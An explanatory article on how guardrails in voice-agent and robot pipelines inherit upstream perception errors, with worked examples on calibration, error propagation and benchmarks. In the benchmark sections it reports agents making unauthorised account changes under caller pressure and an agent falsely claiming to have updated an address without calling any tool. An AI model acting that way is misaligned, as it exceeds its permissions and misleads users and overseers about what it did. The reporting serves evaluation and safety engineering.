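# Safety Checks That Depend on Uncertain Perception in Speech, Language and Robot Pipelines

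## How a safety check inherits errors from the components before it

Many AI agents work as a chain of components. The first turns a raw signal, such as a voice or a camera image, into a transcript, a label or a position. Later components use that output to determine what the agent should do. Before the action takes effect, a safety check (often called a "guardrail" in language systems) can block it, change it or escalate it to a person. The check usually works on the output of the components before it rather than on the raw signal, and treats that output as fact.

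Suppose a clinic's phone agent answers questions about medicines and has one firm rule: if a caller reports taking more than 8 tablets, it must transfer the call to a nurse. The threshold is realistic, since Britain's NHS, in *Paracetamol for adults*, tells adults to take no more than eight 500 mg tablets in 24 hours and to get urgent advice if they have taken more.

A caller gives a number, and the speech recogniser, which turns audio into text, assigns a probability of 0.80 to "six", 0.15 to "sixteen" and 0.05 to "sixty". Each possible interpretation of the audio is called a *reading*. The recogniser passes on only the most likely reading, "six". Six is not more than 8, so the check lets the call continue without a nurse. If the recogniser's probabilities are accurate, there was about a one-in-five chance of an emergency. Later components could not respond to that chance because the recogniser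 did not pass on the other two readings or their probabilities.

The clinic is invented, but similar agents exist. *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the American cancer centre tested a voice agent on its nurse triage line and is now extending it to all eight of its sites. During the trial, the proportion of calls that went straight to a triage nurse fell by nearly two-thirds. As that proportion falls, more callers depend on whatever rule sends a call back to a nurse.

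### From raw signal to action

Engineers call such a chain a modular pipeline. Each component has one job, and engineers can replace it without rebuilding the rest. Here are the stages in order, for the clinic and for an imagined warehouse robot whose detector has labelled a crouching worker as a box.

| Stage | Clinic phone agent | Warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| Raw signal | The caller's voice | A camera image |
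| Recogniser or detector | "I took six tablets" | "Box, 2 metres ahead" |
| Classifier | Intent: question about a medicine | Scene: no people in the aisle |
| Planner | Give the standard dosage advice | Drive past at normal speed |
| Safety check | More than 8 tablets? No | Person within 3 metres? No |
| Action | The agent gives the advice | The robot drives on |

Real systems merge some of these stages. *MTVA-Bench* (Mishra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual voice agent, in which a recogniser turns the caller's speech into text, a language model uses that text to work out how to reply and which software tools to use, and a speech synthesiser reads the reply aloud. The language model serves as both the intent classifier and the planner. Most systems also start with a small voice activity detector, which checks whether the audio contains speech. If it mistakes a quiet word for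 silence, the recogniser never transcribes that word.

At each handoff, a component ordinarily keeps its top reading and discards the rest, often because that is the default setting. Version 1 of Google's speech interface returns at most one hypothesis unless the developer requests more. Requesting more helps only partly, because according to Google's *Class SpeechRecognitionAlternative*, the service sets a confidence figure only for the top alternative, and Google does not guarantee that the figure is accurate. The open-source voice-agent framework Pipecat has a connector for version 2 of the same service, which passes on the text of the first alternative. The connector also attaches the recogniser's full response to the message, so a developer could look there for more, but it does not request extra alternatives, and word-level confidence is off by default.

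A speech recogniser that passes on only its transcript discards its confidence score. The string "six" is identical whether that score was 80% or 99.9%. A safety check that receives only the string must therefore return the same verdict in both cases, and no adjustment to its rule or threshold can separate them.

The loss then gets harder to spot because later components produce their own confidence figures. The clinic's intent classifier might assign 0.99 to "question about a medicine", but that figure applies only to the text it received. It doesn't include the recogniser's uncertainty about whether the text matches what the caller said, so a developer who looks only at the last figure in the chain will think the whole system is very confident.

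### Three things an upstream error can do

| Caller said | Check receives | Verdict | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| sixteen | six | No transfer | Miss |
| six | sixteen | Transfer | False alarm |
| sixteen | sixty | Transfer | Correct verdict about the wrong number |

A *miss* is a hazard that the check lets through. *VoiceSHIELD-Small* (Ranjan, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from payments, in which a recogniser outputs "transfer 100" when the speaker said 1000. Any spending limit between the two amounts would then fail to trigger. A miss can also happen because the check never runs. Suppose the clinic applies its tablet rule only to calls that the intent classifier labels as medicine questions. If the classifier labels this call "book an appointment", the rule won't run, even if the transcript is perfect.

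A *false alarm* is a harmless case that the check blocks or escalates. Each one takes a few minutes of a nurse's time, so frequent false alarms remove the clinic's reason for having a phone agent and probably tempt someone to loosen the rule.

A check can give the same verdict on a wrong input as it would on the true one, and the action still goes wrong. The caller who took sixteen tablets does reach a nurse, but the note on the nurse's screen gives the number as sixty. Mishra and colleagues open with a case of this type, in which a caller wants to move a delivery date and the recogniser garbles one digit of the tracking number. The agent picks the right operation but runs it with the wrong number. A check that tested only whether callers may reschedule deliveries would have correctly approved the request. *MedAstra* (2026) gives a hypothetical medical example, in which a question about hypotension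 (low blood pressure) arrives as a question about hypertension (high blood pressure). A check on medical content could find the resulting answer accurate and safe, even though the patient has the opposite condition. *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades* (2026) finds that one wrong character in Korean can change which question the language model answers.

I would expect this third kind to be the hardest to find afterwards.

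 An audit that compares the check's verdicts with the verdicts it ought to have given will count every such case as a success.

### Why a perfect check does not help

The clinic's rule is a comparison between two numbers, and a programmer can get that exactly right. Suppose that 5% of real overdoses reach the check as a number of 8 or less, and that a poorly written check fails to catch 2% of the rest. Write $r$ for the first share and $m$ for the second. The share of overdoses that the system misses is

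$$r + (1 - r)\,m = 0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.02 = 0.069$$

or 6.9%. Fixing every bug in the check brings $m$ to zero and the total to 5%, and there it stays. Only a change upstream, or a check that receives more than one reading, can bring it lower. A test that feeds the check clean, typed transcripts will not reveal any of this, since it sets $r$ to zero and the perfect check then scores 100%.

Tablet strength matters as well as the number of tablets, and the clinic's rule assumes a strength that nobody asked about. The NHS limit for 1 g paracetamol tablets is four in 24 hours, so a caller who really did take six of those is over it.

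### Why a single speech model does not remove the problem

If converting speech to text causes the errors, an obvious remedy is to remove that step. OpenAI's developer guide *Voice agents* lists three current designs. The chained pipeline lets a developer run policy checks on the text between stages. GPT-Live handles the conversation and delegates reasoning and tool use to a separate backend, which can be an existing text workflow. With the Realtime API, one model interprets the audio, decides what to do and answers in speech.

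A single model still has to settle on one interpretation of what the caller said, and no check can inspect the alternatives. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, projected the intermediate layers of two models that take in speech and produce text onto their output vocabulary, and found the words of the transcript there. The models needed those text representations to do their tasks. One of them, Ultravox, also shared errors with a recogniser-plus-language-model chain built on the same language model. For example, both turned "mountie" into "Amante", lost the clue that pointed to Canada, and answered New York City instead of Toronto. However, most of the errors the two systems shared on a news-sorting task were failures of reasoning over a correct transcript, and the other model, Qwen2-Audio, behaved much less like a chain. Both speech models are also older than the ones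 now in use.

Studies disagree on whether direct models handle noise better. The Korean study found that one direct model beat a comparable chain in noisy conditions, while Billa found chains built on the Whisper recogniser more robust than every direct model tested. Either way, exact values such as tablet counts remain a weak spot. *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026) shows a direct model that got the speaker's request right but changed "rap" to "rock".

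Safety checks often still run on a transcript, even when the voice model receives audio. LiteLLM's *Realtime API Guardrails* describes a gateway that forwards the caller's audio to the voice model, holds back the reply, and gives the guardrail only the transcript. OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents* explains that the built-in guardrails in OpenAI's toolkit run on the transcript of the agent's reply. The caller's transcript comes from a separate recogniser and can arrive after the model has started to respond, and the guide recommends treating it as "a rough guide". In an example from OpenAI's *Transcribing User Audio with a Separate Realtime Request* (2025), that recogniser produced "I had otoo accident" while the voice model correctly replied about an auto accident. The check and the agent can therefore work from different versions of the same sentence, which cannot happen when both receive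 one transcript.

Ranjan and colleagues built a check that classifies the audio directly, without using a transcript. In their test, it let through 7 of 300 malicious clips, and 4 of those 7 had heavy background noise.

### Terms for measuring doubt

*Confidence* is a component's estimate of the probability that its output is right, such as the 0.80 on "six". *Calibration* is how closely that confidence matches how often the component is right. Suppose the clinic's staff listen to 100 calls where the recogniser gave its top reading 0.80. If 80 of those readings were right, the recogniser is calibrated at that level. If only 60 were right, the chance of a wrong number was twice what its confidence implied. Calibration alone doesn't make confidence useful. A recogniser that gives every reading 0.90 and is right nine times in ten is perfectly calibrated, but staff can't use its confidence to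 tell which readings are wrong.

*Expected calibration error* is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, taken over groups of outputs with similar confidence and weighted by the size of each group:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of outputs in group $b$ and $N$ is the total. Suppose 60 outputs have an average confidence of 0.90 and 48 of them (80%) are right, while the other 40 have an average confidence of 0.60 and 24 of them (60%) are right. The error is then $0.6 \times 0.10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.06$. Because the error is an average, it can stay small even when the recogniser is badly overconfident on something rare, such as large tablet counts.

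*Word error rate* is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words spoken. If a speaker says "I took sixteen tablets" and the recogniser outputs "I took six tablets", that is one error in four words, or 25%. In a twenty-word sentence the same error would give a rate of 5%, but the safety check would fail just as completely. The rate also doesn't show what kinds of errors a system makes. Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, tested two commercial recognisers that scored 7.4% and 7.3% on speech in a quiet room. On whispered speech from the same reader they scored 34.7% and 8.8%, and almost all of the difference was missing words.

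*Conformal prediction* uses held-out examples to turn a model's scores into sets or intervals that contain the truth at a chosen rate. Suppose the clinic wants a rate of 90% and has 500 past calls with known tablet counts. For each call, the staff compute one minus the probability that the recogniser gave the true number. They sort the results and take the 451st smallest, because 90% of 501, rounded up, is 451. If that value is 0.90, they keep every reading of a new call that has a probability of at least 0.10. For the caller above, the check would receive "six or sixteen" instead of "six".

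*Coverage* is the share of cases in which the set contains the truth. If the true count is in the set on 900 of 1,000 later calls, coverage is 90%. This rate is guaranteed only on average over calls, not for any one caller. The guarantee also depends on *exchangeability*, the assumption that new cases and calibration cases could be swapped without changing their joint distribution. If the clinic calibrates on daytime calls and then opens a night line, where people whisper, the assumption fails and coverage may fall below 90%.

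## Finding what a check relies on and measuring the damage

The clinic's tablet rule compares one number with 8, but its result depends on several things that other components supply. Anyone who builds or evaluates a check should begin by listing what it depends on. Design documents tend to leave some of these things out, so the list should come from the code. It should include every value the check uses and every condition that must hold before the program runs the check. The developer then traces each value back through the components that produced it, to the raw signal or a stored record.

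A check depends on *content* when it uses an upstream output as evidence for its verdict. It depends on *triggering* when it runs only if an upstream component gives a certain output, as when a bank screens only the calls that its classifier labels "payment". It depends on *context* when its verdict also depends on who is calling, what happened earlier or what the caller is allowed to do.

| Input to the clinic's rule | Source | Dependence | Example of a failure |
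|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tablets | Recogniser | Content | "Sixteen" arrives as "six" |
| Presence of speech | Voice activity detector | Triggering | A quiet answer counts as silence, so no text reaches the rule |
| Label "question about a medicine" | Intent classifier | Triggering | The label is "book an appointment", so the rule does not run |
| Tablets mentioned earlier in the call | Conversation history | Context | "Six more" counts as six |
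| Patient's record | Name and date of birth, as transcribed | Context | The rule uses another patient's limit |

The last row assumes that the clinic sets a lower limit for some patients. Four of the five rows depend on the recogniser's transcript, so one bad transcript can give the rule a wrong number, a wrong label and a wrong patient at once.

The list should also state what the check does when a value is missing. If the program finds no number in the transcript, it may store NaN ("not a number"). In standard floating-point arithmetic, NaN > 8 is false, so the call continues without a nurse.

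When a check is itself a language model, the code shows only what goes into the prompt. The developer can change one input at a time, keep the rest fixed, and note which changes alter the verdict.

### Why a triggering failure leaves no trace

A check normally writes a log entry each time it runs, so if a call never reaches the check, reviewers will find no entry for it.

Suppose 100 callers report overdoses. The classifier mislabels 7 of the calls, so the check runs only on the other 93, and it misses 8 of those. A reviewer who listens to every call in the check's log will find 8 misses in 93, or 8.6%, when the true figure is 15 in 100. More careful review of the log won't correct this, because the 7 skipped calls are absent from both the misses and the total.

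A similar distortion appears in published comparisons. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 voice agents on 213 simulated calls to airline, personnel and IT helplines. The share of conversations in which an agent broke company policy was on average 24.6 percentage points higher for agents that process speech directly than for the other designs. But the researchers warn that an agent that breaks down early in a call has fewer chances to break a policy. They also found that many chained agents often failed to respond to short utterances and spelled-out content. A caller asked "how many tablets?" will probably answer briefly.

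The component that decides whether to run the check should therefore keep the log, recording every call, its label, and whether the check ran. Staff can then run the check silently on a random sample of the skipped calls and listen to the recordings. The rarer the hazard, the more calls they need to sample. Negi, Rawat and Jain (2026), in *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents*, ask for similar evidence when the correct outcome is no action: a rule for when the agent may act, and a trace showing that nothing changed. Only 13 of the 91 evaluations in their survey inspected external records or traces of executed actions.

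When a rule is as easy to run as the clinic's, it may be simpler to remove the dependence by running the rule on every call. This would cause some new false alarms, for instance when a caller wants an appointment on the sixteenth.

### Comparing true inputs with actual ones

To measure the damage, the developer needs recorded cases for which people have established the true inputs. These people should work from the recordings, since a transcript can look complete even when it alters words or omits details, as Microsoft's *Audio Evaluation for Voice Agents* points out. The developer then runs each case through the check twice, first with the true inputs and then with those the upstream components produced.

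Suppose the clinic has 1,000 recorded calls, of which 100 are overdoses.

| Transcript | Intent label | Misses (100 overdoses) | False alarms (900 other calls) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 2 | 9 |
| Actual | True | 8 | 27 |
| True | Actual | 7 | 8 |
| Actual | Actual | 15 | 25 |

The check misses 2 overdoses even with perfect inputs, perhaps because it can't interpret "a dozen". Upstream errors add 13 more. How many of those belong to the recogniser depends on the order in which the developer swaps in the actual outputs. With the transcript first, misses rise by 6, and the label then adds 7. With the label first, misses rise by 5, and the transcript then adds 8. The two orders disagree because the classifier works from the transcript, and bad transcripts cause two extra wrong labels. Averaging over the orders assigns 7 misses to the recogniser and 6 to the classifier. (Game theorists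 call this average the Shapley value.)

The classifier's errors reduce false alarms from 27 to 25, because the check cannot raise a false alarm on a call it never receives. A team that tracked only false alarms would mistake this for an improvement.

A test that used only actual inputs would give just the last row. *Talk2Agent* (2026), which passes recordings of human speakers through a voice interface to a fixed text agent, acknowledges this limit. Its final score combines information lost in the interface with the agent's own ability, failures of the computer environment and chance.

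The developer should also compare the runs call by call and record separately whether the value and the verdict were correct, to catch cases where the check reached the correct verdict from a wrong value.

If the classifier or the check is a language model, the same input can produce different verdicts on different runs. *τ-Elicitation* (Ray and Barres, 2026) ran one voice agent three times on 200 tasks that mostly involved collecting a single value, such as a name or an email address. Its success rate was similar each time (74.5%, 75.5% and 77.0%), but 86 of the 200 tasks changed outcome at least once. Running the true-input test twice shows how many verdicts flip by chance, and only flips beyond that number count as damage from upstream.

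### Injecting errors one component at a time

Recorded calls may contain few of the errors that matter most, so the developer also adds errors on purpose. MTVA-Bench, by Mishra and colleagues, does this without audio. A program drops, doubles or substitutes words in a simulated caller's text, or splits one sentence into several messages, then sends the result to the language model under test. The program saves both the intended and the altered text, so a reviewer can tell an injected error from the model's own mistake. The benchmark's automatic mode never alters the facts that the caller has to convey. The clinic's rule uses exactly those words, so a safety team would need to reverse that setting.

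Word error rate is a poor guide to how many errors to inject. Zhong and Bezzam (2026), in *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard*, compared two recognisers on recordings full of file paths, phone numbers and similar values. Both had a word error rate near 10%, but one preserved 87.31% of the critical values and the other 78.81%. It is better to measure how often the clinic's own recogniser confuses one tablet number with another, and inject those confusions at that rate. Hazardous calls need a separate measurement because they may be harder to transcribe than ordinary ones.

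Other errors occur even when every word is recognized correctly. *Voice Agents Under Acoustic Stress* (Ivry, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer who wants a package sent to 15 Oak Street. A bystander says "fifty" and the agent treats this as the customer's correction, or the customer says "fifty, sorry, fifteen" and the agent places the order before the correction arrives.

Each altered recording needs its own correct answer. If noise leaves "fifteen" audible, the agent should still send the package there. If silence has replaced the word and nothing else reveals it, the agent should ask, and a guess counts as a violation even if it is right. Likewise, the clinic's check should never pass a call as "no overdose reported" if the number of tablets has been cut out.

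### How much speech costs in published tests

Most published benchmarks score whole agents. They show how often a check would receive a wrong value or a wrong action, but not the miss rate of any particular check.

*SpeechGym* (Fan, Li and colleagues, August 2026) came close to a true-input comparison. It tested Qwen3-Omni, an open model that accepts both text and speech, on the same customer-service tasks in each form, with the same tools and the same test of success. The model used a misheard value in 32% of speech runs, against 2% for the equivalent error in text. Tool errors rose from 26% with text to 42% with speech, and runs in which the agent kept repeating a failed call rose from 18% to 29%. A single wrong digit can cause all of these failures, because the database rejects the value and the agent resends it until it runs out of steps. Another copy of the same model spoke the caller's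 lines, so unclear synthetic speech may account for some of the 32%.

Fan and colleagues also saw the agent make unauthorised changes after an insistent caller pressed for them, which a permission check should prevent. They describe this behaviour only qualitatively and give no comparable rate for text, so their result doesn't establish that speech makes it more common. On a separate benchmark, τ-Voice, the same model made unauthorised changes in 23% of tasks before they trained it in SpeechGym and in 10% afterwards.

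*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, March 2026) is a benchmark of 278 tasks in retail, airlines and telecoms. GPT-5, working in text, completed 85% of them. Three commercial voice agents completed 31–51% with clean audio and 26–38% with realistic audio, which added background noise, varied accents and interruptions.

Authentication was the main bottleneck. The agents got names and email addresses wrong even when the caller spelled them letter by letter, and every later step depended on finding the right account. In the terms of the clinic's table, a content error had become a context error. An identity check that receives a misspelled name will correctly report that no such customer exists and turn away a legitimate customer.

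The comparison with GPT-5 overstates how much speech lowers task completion, because the voice agents were different models and had to answer in real time. GPT-4.1, a text model that doesn't reason at length before answering, completed 54% of tasks, only 3 points more than the best voice agent on clean audio.

Ray and colleagues also added the realistic conditions one at a time on the retail tasks. Noise alone lowered scores by an average of 4 points, interruptions and similar behaviour by 7, and accents by 10. These add up to 21, but all the conditions together lowered scores by 17. For xAI's agent, accents alone lowered the score by 18 points, and all the conditions together by only 10. Single-error tests therefore need a final run with the errors combined. The accents came from synthetic voices, which the researchers treat as indicative only.

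Bogavelli and colleagues found that a French accent and coffee-shop noise together cut task completion by an average of 19 points for chained agents, while the average for direct speech models stayed within 5 points of its clean score. This counts in favour of direct models in the disagreement over noise, though some chained agents were much more robust than others.

These scores go out of date quickly. According to Sierra, the company that develops τ-Voice, the best result rose from 30% for a model from August 2025 to 67% for xAI's Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 in April 2026. In May, *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* reported that the testing firm Artificial Analysis got 52.1% from the same Grok model and 39.8% from GPT-Realtime-2. The 15-point difference between the two Grok results suggests that the test set-up matters about as much as the choice of model. In August, Fan and colleagues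 raised Qwen3-Omni's score from 24% to 53% by training it in SpeechGym.

The spring scores don't cover two newer voice models, so a team choosing a model today should run its own comparison. OpenAI gave developers access to GPT-Live-1 on 10 September 2026 (*Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*). xAI's Grok line gained a version 3.0 in October, according to Riley (2026, *Grok Voice 3.0 from SpaceXSI outscores OpenAI and Google…*).

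### Failures that better hearing would not fix

Ray and colleagues examined 91 failed runs and found a mixture of causes, so a better recogniser alone would not be a complete remedy for these scores. Of the 91 runs, 43 were on tasks that two text models had completed but most of the voice agents had failed even with clean audio. The other 48 were on tasks that most of the voice agents had completed with clean audio but failed with realistic audio. The researchers attributed 14 of the failures to the simulated caller and 77 to the agent. Of those 77, 29 were logic errors and 26 were transcription errors. In another 12, the agent made something up. For example, one agent told the customer "I've updated your shipping address" without having called any tool. The remaining 10 were timeouts or cases where the agent stopped responding.

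The text results support the same conclusion. In SpeechGym, Qwen3-Omni's tool-error rate was 26% with text and 42% with speech, so speech added 16 percentage points. In MTVA-Bench, six of the seven language models earned 82–89% of the available points for calling the right tool, but only 65–78% for giving it the right values. Only 53 of the 490 scenarios contained altered or split text, so most of the wrong values must have come from the language models themselves.

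Accurate transcription matters much more when the task is to collect an exact value. Ray and Barres found that a text agent passed all 200 of their tasks, while four voice agents succeeded on 14–41% of them under all three test conditions (ordinary, noisy, and with interruptions). For medicine names, the success rate was about 2%. Reviewers attributed 42 of 81 agent failures to transcription and 16 to logic. Bogavelli and colleagues found that chained agents that transcribed key values more accurately also completed more tasks, with a correlation of 0.93. That correlation is based on only seven agents, and it may partly reflect developers pairing good recognisers with good language models.

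Laskar, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *From Text to Voice*, looked at how speech changes what an agent does. In May 2026 they reported converting 313 written requests into speech with six synthetic voices, and scoring both versions against the same answers. For the three models that they compared in detail, speech lowered the score by 1.8 to 4.8 points. They then took the pairs in which a model handled the written request correctly and the spoken one wrongly:

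| What went wrong in the spoken version | Share of these pairs, by model |
|---|---|
| Right tool, wrong value | 40–57% |
| Wrong decision about whether to call a tool | 26–37% |
| Wrong tool | 6–16% |
| Missing or invalid fields | 3–15% |

Chance probably explains some of these pairs. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live had 229 among 1,878 spoken requests, or 12%, but its overall score fell by only 2.6 points. Although only the overall score gives partial credit, the gap suggests that the model also got many spoken requests right after getting the written versions wrong. Ambiguous wording did far more harm than speech. Rewriting the written requests to be ambiguous lowered Qwen3-Omni's score by 24.6 points, while switching to speech lowered it by 1.8.

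The middle rows of the table matter most for whether a check runs at all. Suppose a shop checks its refund limit only when the agent calls the refund tool. If the agent issues store credit instead, the limit isn't checked, even if every value in the transcript is correct. The shop can avoid this by attaching the check to the step that moves money out of its accounts, whichever tool the agent used.

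## Getting usable confidence from recognisers, classifiers and guard models

Tracing a check's inputs shows which values can be wrong. To respond when a value is uncertain on a particular call, the check also needs a confidence score for each value, which the components before it can produce in several ways.

### Where the figures come from

A speech recogniser or language model builds its output from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The probability of the chosen token is the easiest confidence measure to obtain, because the model has already computed it. If a word contains several tokens, the developer has to combine their probabilities. If "sixteen" consists of "six" at 0.95 and "teen" at 0.50, the mean is about 0.73 and the product about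 0.48. The product is the better guide here, because the word is right only if both parts are.

*Entropy* measures how widely the probability spreads over the possible readings:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

For the clinic's caller, with 0.80 on "six", 0.15 on "sixteen" and 0.05 on "sixty", the entropy is 0.88 bits. It would be zero if one reading had all the probability. Entropy does not depend on what the readings mean. A choice between "five" and "six" can have the same entropy as a choice between "six" and "sixteen", although only sixteen is over the clinic's limit of 8.

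Many recognisers use beam search, which keeps several partial transcripts, extends each by a token and drops those with the lowest total scores. The surviving transcripts are alternative readings, and a runner-up that scores close to the winner is a sign of doubt. Because total scores decide the winner, the winning transcript can include a token that ranked only third at its own step. Softmax can never give such a token a probability above one-third, so the token gets too little confidence when it is right, as Jia and Van hamme explain in *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR* (2026). A small separate estimator can correct for this by learning from recordings with known transcripts to predict whether each word is right.

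With a language model, the developer can also run the same input several times and count how often the answers agree. A robot can use the same kind of vote before it acts. Semantic entropy refines this by grouping answers that mean the same thing before measuring how much the answers vary. The developer can also ask the model to rate its confidence as a number (stated confidence) or ask it whether its own answer is correct (P(True)). *Walking Through Uncertainty* (2026) warns that most evidence for these methods comes from text. An audio model may receive ambiguous recordings, or may rely on what people usually say instead of on the recording.

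Confidence methods that use more computation are not necessarily better. On multiple-choice questions about audio, *Broadening Uncertainty Estimation for Audio Question Answering Across Methods, Formats, and Inputs* (2026) found that the probability of the first answer token, which needs no extra model calls, beat repeated sampling and self-checking on average. Confidence is harder to estimate for a caller's unscripted speech than for a choice between listed answers.

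### Calibration and discrimination

*Discrimination* is how well confidence separates right outputs from wrong ones. A component can have good calibration without it, or the reverse. Suppose two recognisers each transcribe 100 tablet counts and get 90 right:

| | Confidence on the 90 right counts | Confidence on the 10 wrong counts | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recogniser A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
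| Recogniser B | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.104 |

Recogniser A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't separate correct words from errors. Recogniser B is badly overconfident on its errors, yet a check that queries every word scored below 0.97 will catch all ten errors and query no correct words. A check needs discrimination to pick out doubtful words, and calibration to compare expected costs, because that comparison uses the probability's actual value.

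Researchers usually measure discrimination in one of two ways. The *area under the curve*, or AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct output has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The *equal error rate* is the error rate at the threshold where the share of wrong outputs that pass equals the share of correct outputs that fail, so lower is better.

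The best-calibrated source of confidence may not be the best at ranking errors. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) asked six language models whether to flag content as unsafe. Stated confidence was better calibrated than token probability for all six, but token probability was better at ranking their errors, and agreement between repeated samples was weaker. Token probabilities are not always available. OpenAI's interface hid them for GPT-5.4 mini, so Hu could record only that model's stated confidence.

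### What temperature scaling changes

The usual repair for overconfidence is *temperature scaling*. It divides every score $z_i$ by one number, the temperature $T$, before softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities. With $T = 2$, the clinic caller's 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 become 0.59, 0.26 and 0.15. "Six" is still the top reading, so the transcript stays the same. The developer chooses the $T$ that makes the true answers to held-out examples most probable overall.

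If each count has just two candidate readings, applying $T = 2$ to recogniser B lowers its 0.99 to 0.91 and its 0.95 to 0.81. The threshold then has to move from 0.97 to a value between the new figures, and the check queries the same ten counts as before. A single temperature never changes the order of cases by confidence when each has two candidates, but it can when there are more, because the new confidence also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other readings.

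### Whisper in noise

In *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025) measured how reliable a recogniser's confidence remains as noise increases. They added noise with the frequencies and rhythm of speech, but no words, to 400 sentences. Whisper's medium-sized English model transcribed every sentence at 29 signal-to-noise ratios, from +10 to −18 decibels (dB). At +10 dB the speech has ten times the power of the noise, at 0 dB they are equal, and at −18 dB the noise has about 63 times the power of the speech.

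Whisper's word errors rose quickly below 0 dB. Its calibration held until between −5 and −10 dB, so in moderate noise its confidence still indicated fairly well when it was likely to be wrong. From −18 to −5 dB, 11.1% of all tokens were wrong but had confidence above 0.7, so a check that trusted everything above 0.7 would accept all of these errors.

The researchers then trained two small networks to correct the confidence without changing Whisper. One detects tokens that are probably overconfident, using Whisper's top scores, the entropy, the token itself and a summary of the first three seconds of sound. The other gives each of those tokens its own temperature, always above 1, so the correction can only lower confidence. In the −18 to −5 dB range, expected calibration error fell from 0.086 to 0.036, and the share of overconfident errors fell from 11.1% to 6.6%. The equal error rate changed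 little, from 28.8% to 27.8%.

The equal error rate matters most for a check that must pick out wrong words. Suppose 100 tokens in 1,000 are wrong. At an equal error rate of 28.8%, the check misses about 29 wrong tokens and queries about 259 correct ones. At 27.8%, it misses about 28 and queries about 250. Most of the drop in overconfident errors came from lowering confidence in general, including on correct tokens. Only about 30% of the tokens that the first network picked out were overconfident errors. Raising the check's threshold could have had much of the same effect.

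The correction also did harm in milder noise:

| Signal-to-noise ratio | Calibration error before | After | Overconfident errors before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 10 dB | 0.041 | 0.034 | 5.0% | 3.9% |
| 0 to 5 dB | 0.036 | 0.046 | 5.0% | 3.9% |
| −5 to 0 dB | 0.038 | 0.076 | 5.1% | 3.8% |
| −10 to −5 dB | 0.057 | 0.052 | 8.1% | 5.4% |
| −15 to −10 dB | 0.112 | 0.061 | 12.7% | 7.6% |
| −18 to −15 dB | 0.240 | 0.135 | 22.4% | 10.2% |

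Calibration error doubled between −5 and 0 dB. The networks were trained only on recordings at −5 dB or worse, and a phone line with mostly quiet callers would rarely be in that range. Huo and colleagues also removed obvious hallucinations (text with no basis in the audio) before the analysis, so the table omits some of the outputs that are most important for a check to catch.

### How well recognisers flag their own errors

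Other recognisers share this problem with Whisper. Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025), in *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, compared nine recognisers, most of them commercial, on 90 three-minute English recordings. For every transcript they chose the confidence threshold that best separated right words from wrong ones, which they could do only because they already had the correct text. Even with these thresholds, 41% to 55% of the flagged words were real errors, depending on the recogniser, and the flags found 36% to 64% of the errors. The best thresholds averaged 0.55 for AssemblyAI and 0.94 for Google, so a team that changes recogniser can't keep its old threshold.

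They also asked 36 German speakers to correct Whisper transcripts while the audio played, with and without highlights on low-confidence words. People removed 47% of the errors without highlights, 48% with a moderate number and 45% with many. Of the 16 people who commented on the highlights, ten found them irritating.

Unlike a reader with no time to replay the audio, an automatic check can act on every flag. If it only asks the caller to repeat a number, it is acceptable for half the flags to be wrong. Unflagged errors are a bigger problem. Some of them can't be flagged, because a word that the recogniser dropped has no confidence score. Kuhn and colleagues had to leave out 7,489 such words. If a caller says "six, no, sixteen" and the recogniser drops the last two words, the remaining "six" may have a high confidence score, which is justified because the caller did say "six".

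In July 2026, Jia and Van hamme published an estimator meant to improve confidence scores using information that beam search already produces. For each token, it uses the score, the rank, the four highest scores at that step, and the total scores of the tokens before and after. It has about 600 parameters and adds less than a tenth of a millisecond per utterance. On audiobook recordings, it cut the expected calibration error for tokens from 1.75% to 0.30%. The *maximum calibration error*, which is the gap between confidence and accuracy in the worst group of outputs, fell more, from 20.04% to 4.50%.

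For a safety check, whole words matter more than tokens. The word version of the estimator gave these results:

| Test recordings | Source of confidence | Maximum calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks | Softmax | 17.91% | 0.931 |
| Audiobooks | Estimator trained on audiobooks | 8.17% | 0.899 |
| Volunteers with US accents | Softmax | 47.21% | 0.792 |
| Volunteers with US accents | Estimator trained on audiobooks | 32.78% | 0.778 |
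| Volunteers with US accents | Estimator trained on volunteers | 12.15% | 0.891 |

On audiobooks, the estimator improved calibration, but plain softmax was better at ranking right words above wrong ones. On the volunteers' recordings, where the recogniser got nearly half the words wrong, an estimator trained on audiobooks was still badly calibrated. Training on similar recordings fixed most of the miscalibration and also improved the ranking. Jia and Van hamme found no such ranking gain on noisy or conversational speech, where the estimator's AUC was lower than softmax's or about the same.

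In the clinic, the estimator can't detect a near tie between "six" and "sixteen" because it scores only the top transcript.

### Confidence in the value the check uses

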